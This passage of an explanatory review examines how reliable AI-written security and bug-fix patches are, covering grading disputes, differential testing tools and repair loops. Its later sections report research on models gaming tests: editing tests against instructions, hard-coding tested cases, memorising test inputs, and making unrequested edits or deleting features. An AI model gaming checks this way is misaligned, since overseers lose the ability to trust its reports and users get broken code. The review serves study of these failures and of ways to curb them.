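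The 26% isn't directly comparable with the roughly 80% that Team Atlanta's best configurations achieved. Team Atlanta's figure is a share of patches that had passed the build, the tests and the PoC, whereas Mierczuk and colleagues counted every attempt they had not excluded. The six vulnerabilities are also much harder than average, and results varied widely among them. Mierczuk and colleagues concluded that highly automated repair is, at present, more likely to do harm or hide a vulnerability than to fix it, but six difficult bugs are too few to support such a general claim.

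### The critics' case

The security company Trail of Bits published a critical review of the study in September 2026. According to the summary in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026), some of the study's prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test their work, and the researchers used the models' default reasoning settings instead of the highest available. After excluding cases in which the model seemed to have used the official fix, Trail of Bits found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit that came with the task. It acknowledges that this figure greatly overstates how many patches were real repairs. Wheeler adds that news reports often omitted that the study covered only complex vulnerabilities.

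flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a post on a security blog, concentrates on the grading and on the lack of a human baseline:

- The models graded their own and each other's patches, so they could have shared the same blind spots.
- Their grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time.
- The official fix for Copy Fail, which the graders treated as correct, contained an off-by-one error that the kernel's maintainers corrected in the next commit. The same error appeared in 248 of the models' patches, and the graders caught it in 24.
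- For Chrome, around 40% of the patches that took the right general approach only moved the vulnerability to another part of the code. The graders passed many of these as clean.
- The study did not measure how often people would have fixed the same vulnerabilities correctly.

Most of these facts come from the FLAWED paper, so the accusation of disinformation in the post's title is hard to justify. The points about method are still good.

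Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, criticises the scholarship of *FLAWED*. *FLAWED* claims very little prior work exists in its area, cites only 19 sources and omits Meta's AutoPatchBench. Its "peer review" consisted of comments from three people in the industry. These faults are a reason to read *FLAWED* with care, but they don't show that its results are too high or too low.

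Both grading errors that flyingpenguin describes made the models look better than they were. If the graders passed as clean all 224 patches in which they missed the off-by-one error, the true share of clean fixes would be about 22% instead of 26%. The wrong guidance and the bans on testing in the prompts, however, made the models do worse than they would for a careful team.

The effect of the prompts is less clear. In 1Password's revised figures, correct guidance raises the share of clean fixes only from 26% to 31%. But before the revision, flyingpenguin quoted fix rates from the original paper of 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance. The two versions may measure success or group the prompts differently. The criticism of the reasoning settings applies mainly to ChatGPT 5.5, which ran at medium effort, because the default for Opus 4.8 was already high.

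Some of the critics have an interest in the outcome. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the company's partnership with OpenAI to find and fix bugs in open-source software, and the FLAWED paper criticises two patches from that project. Hussain and the FLAWED paper's three authors all used to work at Trail of Bits. 1Password used the paper to launch a new research team.

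1Password replied that the study was meant to reflect plausible working conditions for developers, including default settings, limited budgets and mistaken information about the cause of a bug. The company accepted that these constraints may have limited what the tools could do, and said stronger verification was the next thing to study. It has released all 6,480 patches and its software so that others can check the grades. The reply is a fair answer on the prompts and settings, since developers often do start with a wrong idea of the cause, but it doesn't address the unreliable grading.

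### How 86% and 26% can both be right

Trail of Bits counted patches that blocked one exploit. 1Password's 26% is the share of patches that closed every known route to the vulnerability, added no new one and kept the program's other behaviour intact. A patch can easily block one exploit without meeting all three of 1Password's criteria.

Suppose both sets of results apply to the same 100 patches. This is only a rough illustration, because Trail of Bits counted about half as many patches as 1Password did.

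| Out of 100 patches | Number |
|---|---|
| Block the supplied exploit | 86 |
| Also close every other known route and add no new vulnerability | 46 |
| Also leave unrelated behaviour unchanged | 26 |

Of the 86 patches that block the exploit, 40 would then leave another way in or open a new one, and 20 more would fix the vulnerability but change something else. A loop that tested patches only by replaying the exploit would accept all 86, though 60 of them (70%) would be wrong. Codex's results on PatchBench show a similar gap on different bugs.

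The Exim, Chrome and Spring AI maintainers can test a patch against the exploit in seconds, but someone has to understand the surrounding code to tell whether the patch belongs among the 26. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that this often takes at least as much understanding as writing a good patch. If so, a model saves little work on bugs of this kind, even though each attempt costs less than $3.

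### How often people get fixes wrong

People also write faulty fixes. The usual reference for how often, *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011), sampled fixes for bugs in released versions of Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system, and found that at least 14.8% to 24.4% were wrong and had affected users. Concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of operations that run at once, were the hardest common type to fix correctly, with 39% of fixes wrong. Developers who had never worked on the files wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes. A coding agent is usually in a similar position, and the Wireshark patches show the kind of mistake that can result.

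The 20% for Team Atlanta's best configurations falls within this range, but this doesn't mean that the agents are as good as people. Yin and colleagues counted only the mistakes that had come to light in fixes developers had already released. Team Atlanta's reviewers searched every patch for mistakes before anyone had used it, and the same scrutiny would probably have found more errors in the human fixes. The bugs also differ, since most of the AIxCC vulnerabilities are artificial and many of the operating-system bugs had nothing to do with security.

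The FLAWED paper describes two more recent cases of human fixes. The official fix for Copy Fail contained an off-by-one error. The maintainers of freenginx, a web server, replaced a patch from Trail of Bits with their own and introduced a crash that any client could trigger. flyingpenguin points out that these are the only two cases where the paper lets readers check the first human fix, and both fixes were faulty. Two cases are too few to give an error rate, and these two attracted attention because something had gone wrong.

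Copy Fail allows one small comparison between the models and the maintainers on the same bug. The maintainers' off-by-one error appeared in 248 of the models' 783 patches for it (32%). The other 535 avoided that mistake but may contain others. For a proper baseline, researchers would have to give the same vulnerabilities to experienced developers and have reviewers judge all the patches without knowing who or what wrote them.

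## Finding side effects by running the old and new program side by side

A repair loop working on a new bug has no reference patch, and few teams can have an expert spend a week checking the fix. The unpatched program is available, though, and differential execution uses it as the oracle. It runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and looks for differences.

*Quantitative Symbolic Patch Impact Analysis* (2026) describes the ideal patch in terms of two sets of inputs. The attack surface is every input that triggers the vulnerability. The patch impact surface is every input on which the old and new programs behave differently. A secure patch must change the program's behavior on the whole attack surface. A patch that makes the program halt on every input meets this requirement but leaves the program useless. Ideally the two sets are identical, so the patch changes the program's behavior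 on every input that triggers the vulnerability and on no other input.

DeepDiff, the tool behind the OpenSC example, looks for changes outside the attack surface. Sarker and Lahiri start from benign inputs, those that the unpatched program handles without crashing, and define three further terms:

- A witness input is a benign input on which the patched program behaves differently from the unpatched one.
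- A patch is functionally divergent if it has at least one witness input.
- A patch is plausible relative to a finite set of benign inputs if none of them is a witness.

If the old and new programs behave differently on even one input, the patch changed something. Finding no difference on 50 inputs doesn't prove that the programs agree on any other input, and the 3/n bound from random testing doesn't apply to these inputs either.

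DeepDiff also can't show that the vulnerability is gone, because it ignores every input that crashed the old program. A patch that stops only the reported crash may have no witness, so a loop still needs to replay the PoC and related attacks.

### Recording and comparing behaviour

DeepDiff compares the programs in five steps:

1. It uses the crash report, the code change or both to identify the affected function.
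2. In both programs, it adds code to that function that records each variable after the program writes to it. The resulting record is a write trace.
3. It runs each input on the unpatched program and discards any that crash it.
4. It runs both programs on a remaining input and normalises the two traces, which means removing differences that don't matter.
5. If the traces still differ, it returns the input as a witness. Otherwise it tries the next one. If it runs out of inputs, the patch is plausible relative to that set.

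Normalisation is necessary because memory addresses vary between runs. DeepDiff uses simple rules to recognise writes that involve memory, such as writes through a pointer, and ignores differences in addresses. It also ignores the order of writes. These rules could hide a real fault, such as a patch performing two steps in the wrong order.

Recording one function takes much less computation than recording the whole program, but it can miss side effects elsewhere. It can also flag harmless edits, because a correct patch that renames or adds a variable may change the traces without changing the program's output. A witness therefore proves only that the traces differ. Sarker and Lahiri attribute 29% of DeepDiff's false alarms to such weaknesses in the analysis.

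### The patches in the test

Sarker and Lahiri tested DeepDiff on 118 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 40 C and C++ projects. They chose cases in which the vulnerability and the fix were in the same function and the developers had changed at most three blocks of code. They then mechanically generated altered versions of the developers' patches, each with one to three small changes. Of the 496 wrong patches, 245 still crashed on the PoC, so an ordinary loop would have rejected them. The test used the other 251, along with 134 correct patches, which were the developers' own patches and altered versions that turned out to be equivalent to them.

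Every wrong patch in this set is therefore very close to a correct one. The set leaves out many of the mistakes that reviewers found in models' patches, such as a fix in the wrong function or a rewrite of the surrounding code. Some of these would be easier for DeepDiff to catch than an altered bound. Others, such as fixes that only treat the symptom, might have no witness, so the results could be too high or too low for patches that models write.

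The labels also don't quite match what DeepDiff detects. Sarker and Lahiri count a patch as wrong if it isn't equivalent to the developers' patch, but DeepDiff compares the patched program with the old one. If a wrong patch differs from the developers' patch only on inputs that used to crash, there is no witness for DeepDiff to find.

### How to find a witness

The simplest way to get benign inputs is to alter the PoC. DeepDiff replaces pairs of neighbouring bytes with small numbers, then makes random changes if it needs more inputs. It can also search for inputs that fall just short of the crash condition, where an off-by-one error might show up.

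Another way is to ask a language model for inputs that reach the patch without causing a crash, giving it the patched code, the PoC, the crash report and the program that feeds inputs to the code.

In the most elaborate method, Claude Opus 4.6 reads both versions of the code without running them and proposes witnesses. Each witness gives a condition on the input, the path such an input takes through each version, and the expected difference in behaviour. A second agent turns each witness into an actual input. Sarker and Lahiri noticed that the model reported nonexistent regressions much more often when it didn't have to spell out the paths.

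| Source of benign inputs | Wrong patches flagged (recall) | Correct patches flagged (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered copies of the PoC | 10% | 6% |
| Model prompted with the code and crash report | 46% | 16% |
| Model-proposed witnesses, each run on its own patch | 64% | 18% |
| Model-proposed witnesses, run on all patches | 71% | 30% |

Running benign inputs catches few wrong patches unless the behaviour of the old and new programs is compared. Sarker and Lahiri caught 64% of the wrong patches with the comparison, but only 6% when they ran the same inputs and looked just for build failures and new crashes.

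Altering the PoC did little better than that. Many altered inputs probably either still crash or fail before they reach the patched code. The PoC may be a better starting point for finding incomplete fixes than for finding side effects, which can be much further from the original failure. In *Improving Patch Correctness Analysis via Random Testing and Large Language Models*, Molina, Copia and Gorla collected faulty fixes by Java developers and found that in about 70% of cases, the test that exposed the problem differed from the original failing test only in its input and assertions.

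Running more inputs takes more computing time and produces more false alarms, because the extra inputs also uncover changes that the developers made on purpose. Using every proposed witness on all the patches raised recall by 7 points and false alarms by 12.

The model's proposals yielded 2,898 benign inputs, and 1,876 of these (65%) made the two programs behave differently. Flagging every patch for which the model proposed a witness, without running anything, caught 79% of the wrong patches with 19% false alarms. This was better than running the inputs, but the test may have made it easier. A model reading the code can probably spot a negated condition or a swapped operator easily, while models' own mistakes may look more natural. A witness that someone has run is also more useful to a developer, who can reproduce the difference instead of trusting the model's account.

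Adding one well-chosen input can catch many wrong repairs that typical inputs miss. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that needed repair after an upgrade of Python, Node.js or SQLite. The expected outputs came from running the old program on the old version. For 52 tasks, the researchers listed every repair that could be built from a fixed menu of code fragments, and measured the share of wrong repairs that passed with each set of inputs. With typical inputs, 41.0% passed. Adding one edge case based on the release notes cut this to 6.5%, and adding up to three inputs from a low-cost model, GPT-5.6-luna, cut it to 7.0%.

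The edge case helped less with some programs that models wrote from scratch. Among wrong programs that ran cleanly, it cut the share that passed from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6-luna. GPT-5.6-luna wrote few wrong programs, so its figures are less certain, but they fit the earlier finding that stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch.

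### When a correct fix changes benign behaviour

Methods like DeepDiff assume, as Williams and colleagues state, that a correct patch won't significantly change the program's behaviour beyond fixing the bug. This assumption can fail if the old program did the wrong thing on a benign input without crashing.

Sarker and Lahiri found this in two of OpenSC's own fixes. In one, the code checks a result that is negative if an error occurred. The original developers wrote the condition incorrectly, so when the result was zero, the program freed a file record and then tried to read that record.

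| Result | Old program | Developers' fix |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Frees the record, then reads it and crashes | Keeps the record and continues |
| Negative | Ignores the error and continues | Frees the record and returns the error |

An input that leads to a negative result counts as benign because the old program doesn't crash on it. The fix changes the program's behaviour on that input, so DeepDiff flags the change, even though the error check was clearly meant to cause it.

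In the other case, a loop reads a length from the data on each pass and subtracts that length plus one from the number of bytes left. If the length equals the number of bytes left, the result should be −1, but the variable can't hold negative numbers, so it wraps round to a huge value. The developers made the loop stop in this case. They also added a second condition that limits how far the loop can read, which affects some inputs that never caused a crash. Sarker and Lahiri treat the change as intended because the developers made it. If a model had added the same condition without being asked, a reviewer would have had to work out whether it was a sensible precaution or a side effect.

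This difficulty disappears when a change isn't supposed to alter behaviour. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked six models to simplify or speed up short Python programs, then ran the old and new versions on 1,000 to 2,000 generated inputs each and counted any difference as an error. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the rewrites changed the program's behaviour, and about 21% of those passed the existing tests. The models are old, but the result is a reason to check any refactoring that a repair tool adds to its fix.

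### Filtering out intended changes

Sarker and Lahiri tried several ways of separating intended changes from regressions. The most successful was to flag a patch only if at least one witness was "strong", meaning it included an explanation of how the program's observable behaviour changed. This cut false alarms from 18% to 13%, while recall fell only from 64% to 62%. Requiring several witnesses also reduced false alarms but missed more wrong patches. Having a separate model judge the observed differences gave a worse overall balance than using no filter or requiring one strong witness.

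To see what these rates would mean for a team, suppose 1,000 patches have passed a loop's other checks and 20% of them are wrong, about the same share as for Team Atlanta's best configurations.

| Check | Wrong patches flagged (of 200) | Correct patches flagged (of 800) | Share of flagged patches that are wrong | Share of unflagged patches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 20% |
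| Altered copies of the PoC | 20 | 48 | 29% | 19% |
| Proposed witnesses, own patch | 128 | 144 | 47% | 10% |
| Proposed witnesses, own patch, strong only | 124 | 104 | 54% | 10% |
| Proposed witnesses, all patches | 142 | 240 | 37% | 9% |

If each proposed witness were run on its own patch, DeepDiff would flag 272 patches (27%), of which 128 would be wrong and 144 correct. Rejecting every flagged patch would therefore discard more correct fixes than wrong ones, and about 10% of the remaining patches would still be wrong. It makes more sense to have someone review the flagged patches first, using the witnesses, as Sarker and Lahiri suggest.

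The 20% comes from expert review of model-written patches, while DeepDiff's rates come from altered and developer-written patches. Correct model-written patches may contain more unnecessary edits than developers' patches, which would cause more false alarms.

### Using the description of a change

Outside security, developers usually explain a change in a pull request, and a tool can compare the differences in behavior with that explanation. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) describes Testora, which does this for Python projects. A model writes tests for the changed code, Testora runs them on the old and new versions, and a model judges whether each difference matches the pull request's title, description and discussion.

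One pull request for SciPy, a scientific library, was meant to let a function for estimating entropy accept more types of array. After the change, the function returned 2.5285 instead of 2.3588 for the same list of numbers. The pull request's description gave no reason for the result to change, so Testora reported it, and the developers confirmed and fixed the bug. Testora found 19 regressions that the projects had already merged. Thirteen were still present when Pradel checked, and developers confirmed 10 of those.

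Pradel also labelled 164 differences by hand, of which only 25 were unintended. When the model only had to classify each difference as intended or unintended, it caught 91% of the unintended ones (about 23), but only 24% of its warnings were right, which meant more than 70 false alarms. Pradel then had it answer five questions, including whether the difference was more than a change in formatting and whether the test used valid inputs. This raised the share of correct warnings to 58% and cut the false alarms to about 11, but the model now caught only 60% of the unintended differences (about 15).

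Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness. They asked the model that wrote the test inputs to also mark those for which the fixed program should still give the old output. When they kept only those inputs, the share of wrong repairs that passed rose from 7.0% to 15.7%. The model had often marked the most revealing inputs as ones where the old behaviour was no longer required.

Better test generation finds more differences, but most of them are intended. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) improves on Testora by finding which public functions lead to the changed code and showing the model how to call them. After each round, it also gives the model a list of the changed lines its tests missed. DiffTestGen found a difference in 350 of 439 pull requests, compared with 251 for Testora using the same model. A version of Testora that ran more than four times as many tests as DiffTestGen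 found differences in only 277, so knowing how to reach the changed code seems to matter more than the number of tests.

For 70 of the pull requests, only DiffTestGen found a difference. Testora's classifier marked seven of these as regressions, and Hu and colleagues confirmed five by hand. They didn't report a manual check of the other 63, so the classifier may have missed regressions among them.

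Comparing old and new behaviour also can't reveal that a patch failed to make an intended change. *PatchGuru* (Le-Cong, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Marshmallow, a Python library for converting and checking data. Its developers wanted it to accept file addresses without a host name, such as `file:///var/storage/somefile.zip`. Their patch works if the address starts with `file`, but not if it starts with `FILE`. Both the old and new versions reject the uppercase address, so comparing them shows no difference.

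PatchGuru avoids this problem by having a model turn the description into assertions before judging the patch. Some cover behavior that should stay the same, and others cover behavior the patch should change or add. In the Marshmallow case, one assertion required the new version to accept the uppercase address, and that assertion failed. Across 400 pull requests, PatchGuru gave 39 warnings, 24 of them correct, while Testora gave 22, 7 of them correct. Seven of PatchGuru's 24 correct warnings were about errors in the description, not in the code. Eight of its 15 false alarms came from inputs that wouldn't occur in real use.

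PatchGuru's assertions are only as good as the patch's description. A crash report from a fuzzer contains no statement of what the program should do, so this approach is harder to apply to many of the vulnerabilities in DeepDiff's test. If the same model writes both the patch and its description, it may describe an unnecessary change as intended.

Another option is to ask the engineer who made the change whether the new behaviour is expected. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates tests that pass on the existing code but fail on a proposed change. Models and fixed rules first screen out likely false alarms, which cut human review by about 70%. Reviewers then pick the most promising cases and ask the engineer about them.

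In about six weeks, they contacted 41 engineers and confirmed eight bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. The other engineers took at most a few minutes to dismiss the question. Becker and colleagues found that describing the change in behaviour helps more than showing the test. An engineer can quickly say whether a value should have changed from true to false, but needs far longer to check whether items in a large data structure should have changed order. If a model wrote the fix, the question would have to go to a maintainer, who may not know the changed code as well as an engineer who had just written it.

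## What happens when the model repairs against the checks

In most of the studies so far, researchers applied the stronger check once, to a finished patch. In a repair loop, the model also sees check results while it works and can keep changing the patch until it passes. The checks then guide the repair as well as screening the result. In the refund example, a failure message such as "expected 0, got −5" contains the exact result the test requires, and a patch that returns 0 for that single input would pass.

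### Refining patches against generated tests

Most bug reports come without a test, so many repair systems have a model write one. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such tests can be trusted on 449 issues from SWE-bench Verified. One existing tool wrote a patch for each issue and another wrote a reproduction test, both using the same language model. Neither tool saw the developers' tests. The researchers then judged the patches using those tests and the project's existing ones.

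When the generated test was used only to filter patches, 229 patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it, and 50 of those (21.8%) failed the developers' or existing tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of the 176 patches that passed (33.0%) failed those tests.

Ahmed and colleagues then made passing the generated test the model's goal. When a patch failed, a loop sent the model the code for both the patch and the test, the error output and extra information, such as the line that seemed faulty. The model could change the patch or the test, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers repeated the experiment with the test's code hidden, then again without the extra information as well. In that last version, the model was told only whether the test had passed.

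| Patches that passed the generated test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Wrong | GPT-4o | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patch, no feedback | 229 | 50 (22%) | 176 | 58 (33%) |
| Added by feedback, test code shown | 22 | 14 (64%) | 22 | 13 (59%) |
| Added by feedback, test code hidden | 18 | 13 (72%) | 17 | 12 (71%) |
| Added by feedback, pass or fail only | 14 | 8 (57%) | 16 | 11 (69%) |

When the models were shown the test code, feedback raised the overall share of passing patches that were wrong from 21.8% to 25.5% for Claude and from 33.0% to 35.9% for GPT-4o.

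Most of the patches that feedback added were wrong, but feedback may not be the main reason. The added patches were for issues where the first patch had failed, so the issues were probably harder than average, and repeated attempts at hard bugs produce a larger share of wrong patches even without feedback. If the models had mainly been copying answers from the tests, hiding the test code should have helped more than it did, though the groups are too small to rule out a moderate effect.

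The benefit was also smaller than it looks, because Claude's eight correct refined patches produced a net gain of five issues out of 220. One of the eight replaced a first patch that was already correct. In two other cases, the first patch was correct but failed a faulty generated test, and the loop turned it into a wrong one.

One Django issue shows how a refined patch can go wrong. Django's admin pages displayed stored JSON data with Python's single quotes instead of JSON's double quotes. The generated test checked only the simple example from the issue. The first patch failed it, and the refined patch passed by converting the value to JSON and showing an "empty" placeholder if the conversion failed. But some values can't be converted, and the developers' tests require Django to display those as they are, whereas the refined patch would show the user an empty field.

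Better tests make feedback safer. When Ahmed and colleagues ran the loop with the developers' own tests for each issue, only 5.8% of Claude's passing patches and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke the project's existing tests. But a team rarely has such tests before someone has fixed the bug.

### When one model writes both the patch and the test

Suppose orders of 50 or more should ship free, but a model misreads the bug report as saying "more than 50". The model writes a patch that charges for shipping on an order of exactly 50, and a test that checks for that charge. The test passes because it contains the same mistake as the patch. *Who Verifies the Builder?* calls this a common-mode failure, the engineering term for two parts failing together from one cause.

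A second check catches far fewer additional faults when it tends to miss the same ones as the first. Two checks that each miss 20% of faults will together miss 4% if their errors are independent, but 20% if they always miss the same faults. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a model reviewing code from its own model family, with no outside specification, is close to the second case.

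Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured the effect on small Python tasks. They collected faulty programs from five models and had the same models write tests both in the conversation where the model had produced the faulty program and in a new one with only the task description. Tests written in the original conversation detected about 14% of the faults, and tests written in the new one detected about 25%.

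The researchers kept only hard faults, as Hamidi and colleagues did, so the difference between the two figures is more useful than either figure alone. The difference appeared in all five models, and asking a model to reason step by step or to check its tests afterwards didn't remove it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests when it also had to verify them, but those tests caught fewer faults than the ones it wrote from the description alone.

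The cause is probably the expected results, since tests written from the description often exercised fewer faults but asserted the right answer more often. Hamidi and colleagues similarly found that, on one benchmark, even deliberately vague task descriptions led to better tests than a full description accompanied by the faulty code. A repair loop should therefore generate the reproduction test from the bug report, in a separate conversation, before the model writes a patch.

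If the same model writes the tests in a fresh conversation, its mistakes in the tests are still somewhat correlated with its mistakes in the fix. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined about 650 partly correct programs and found that many had the same underlying fault even when they failed different tests. The faults were concentrated in particular models. This supports using a different model for the tests, but the study didn't measure how much that would help.

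Using another model as a reviewer doesn't seem to be enough. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten recent models judge 1,090 wrong and 1,090 correct implementations, all written by the same ten models. The reviewers were right 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Seven of them, including Claude Opus 5.5, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, including GPT-6 Astra, were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The reviewers judged each implementation separately, whereas Team Atlanta's model did better by comparing several patches for the same vulnerability.

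In the same study, each agent relied on its own tests while working through 20 change requests in a row for one Python project, and submitted each change when it judged the work finished. The requests covered software changes in general, not only bug fixes. Agents completed 95% of the requests when they handled each one separately, starting from correct code. But only 51% of the sequences ended with every hidden test passing, because later changes built on earlier mistakes that the agents' own tests had missed.

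### Passing tests that can't be passed honestly

The mistakes described so far could all be honest, but a model can also satisfy a test in a way that defeats its purpose. To measure this, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the task description. For example, a test might require a function that recognises prime numbers to answer that 7 is not prime. A program can pass such a test only by violating the description, so the pass rate measures how often the model cheats.

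The agents could read and edit the tests, but their instructions said not to change them and to stop and report if a test was wrong. On SWE-bench tasks where one expected test result had been altered, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time. When the tests contained two contradictory requirements, the rate was 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the shorter programming puzzles with one altered result. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others also wrote code that treated the tested cases differently.

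These rates apply only when no honest solution can pass. Such cases occur in practice. OpenAI's audit found many SWE-bench tasks whose tests reject valid fixes. When a loop accepts only passing fixes, an agent facing such a test has to cheat to succeed.

Newer models still cheat on impossible coding problems. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a cheating rate of 37.5%, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. Anthropic's rates can't be compared directly with Zhong and colleagues' because the problems were different.

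METR, which evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate of any public model it had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's estimate of how long a task the model can complete ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. The same model, running in Codex, came first on PatchBench.

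In a third 2026 study, *Open-Endedness Bench*, agents training other models also worked backwards from the test results. In 22 of the 24 violations by GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the agent looked up which test questions its model had failed, wrote training examples to cover them, and ran the test again. On one task, a set of maths problems, no agent cheated, so the rate of cheating depends on the opportunity as well as on the model.

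It can be hard to separate cheating from incomplete work. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 programs, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined them. Nearly all agents passed almost every visible test, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs, which is clearly cheating. But Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as "reward hacking", and much of it may come from features the agent honestly failed to connect. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits that explanation.

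### Damage to programs that were already correct

A repair loop can also start from a false bug report. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, studied what happens when a model repeatedly looks for bugs in a program with no test to stop it. They took 40 C++ solutions to each of 20 competition problems. Some solutions were correct and others were wrong. In each round, the model saw only the current program, not the problem it was meant to solve or any earlier version. It could fix whatever bugs it found or answer that there were none. The researchers used hidden tests to check whether each version was correct.

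| Model and editing method | Correct programs broken per round | Wrong programs fixed per round |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one edit at a time | 29.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole program rewritten | 16.5% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one edit at a time | 42.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole program rewritten | 9.9% | 1.9% |

The table shows results without random variation in the models' output. With some randomness, single edits still broke about 20% of correct programs per round, but rewriting the whole program broke less than 2%.

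If each round breaks a correct program with probability β and fixes a wrong one with probability α, the share of correct programs tends towards α / (α + β), however many were correct at the start. For Gemini this would be 7% with single edits and 38% with full rewrites. These figures are rough because the rates differed between programs and many runs stopped changing or cycled between versions. In one such cycle, Gemini changed a length calculation from `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, then changed it back in the next round, each time explaining why the other version was wrong.

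Both models are small and far behind current ones, and neither was given the programs' purpose. Regression tests would also have caught some of the damage. The experiment shows how a loop behaves with almost no outside information, and the rates would probably be much lower for a current agent with a bug report and tests.

Stronger agents still edit code that needs no change. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified after applying the developers' fixes. The right response was to leave the code alone, but the agents changed it in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers counted any change to the code itself, harmful or not. Such edits matter because many bug reports are duplicates or out of date.

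In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 edited correct pull requests in all 25 runs when asked to review and fix them. Fable 5.1 made unnecessary edits in 20 of its 25 runs and removed the new feature in the other five. When an external rule checker ran first and found nothing to fix, the agents changed nothing in any run. The exact rates are unreliable because there were only five pull requests, but the difference between runs with and without the checker is very large.

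*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a larger study of formal specifications, points to the same conclusion. When a language model diagnosed the errors, repair broke 11.8% of the correct specifications, more than it fixed. The share fell to 1.3% when a conventional program diagnosed the errors.

False alarms did less harm in an experiment by Cuadron and Gupta, who told GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that some correct changes had failed verification. The work passed its hidden tests after about 98% of the resulting repair rounds. Unlike the models in Wang-Lin and colleagues' study, these agents had a written description of what each change should do.

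### Hidden tests, locked tests and fewer attempts

Hiding the tests reduced cheating in Zhong and colleagues' experiment to nearly zero, partly because a model can hardly aim for a wrong answer it has never seen. It also made the agents worse at the solvable tasks. A model can still tailor its patches to a hidden test if it is told the results, as the pass-or-fail row in Ahmed and colleagues' results suggests. A team can keep two sets of tests, one for feedback and one that runs only on the finished patch. If the loop tries again every time a patch fails the second set, that set also gradually stops being an independent check.

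Making the tests read-only stopped agents from passing by editing them, and agents still solved ordinary tasks about as well as before. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. A model can still write code that works only for the cases the tests check.

Limiting attempts has a modest effect. Across the models Zhong and colleagues tested, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average success rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the average cheating rate on contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. A low limit sacrifices few repairs, because later rounds add fewer. When Cuadron and Gupta repeatedly told GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 only that their work had failed, the share of mistakes repaired rose from 30% after one round to between 54% and 59% after eight, and no round after the fourth added more than 3 percentage points.

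One round of feedback that named the failing tests achieved about as much as three rounds that said only that the fix was rejected. However, Cuadron and Gupta used the same hidden tests to give feedback and to judge the result, so some of the repairs may fit those tests without being fully correct. A single round of feedback after each failed request also increased by 3 to 9 percentage points the share of sequences in which a change broke a previously passing test.

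Instructions can greatly reduce cheating, but not reliably. On contradictory programming puzzles, telling GPT-5 to stop and report faulty tests, rather than just telling it to pass the tests, cut its cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench tasks, a similar change only cut the rate from 66% to 54%.

### Permission to decline

Zhong and colleagues got better results on those SWE-bench tasks when they let agents end a task by flagging it for a person. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss on ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

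Permission to make no change also reduced unnecessary edits in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment. Given only the bug report, GPT-5.4 mini correctly left already-fixed code unchanged in 60.5% of cases. That fell to 47.5% when the prompt told it to reproduce the bug before fixing it, and rose to 88.5% when the prompt also told it to make no change if the bug was gone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 65.0% to 80.5% with the same permission. Neither model became clearly worse at fixing bugs that nobody had tried to fix.

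Both models became worse at noticing incomplete fixes when they had permission to decline. The researchers applied wrong patches from a weaker model to 150 issues, so each still needed work. Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of these cases with the plain bug report, and in 81.3% with permission to decline. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figure rose from 77.3% to 93.6%. Code will often be in this state when a loop retries after a failed repair or takes over from another agent.

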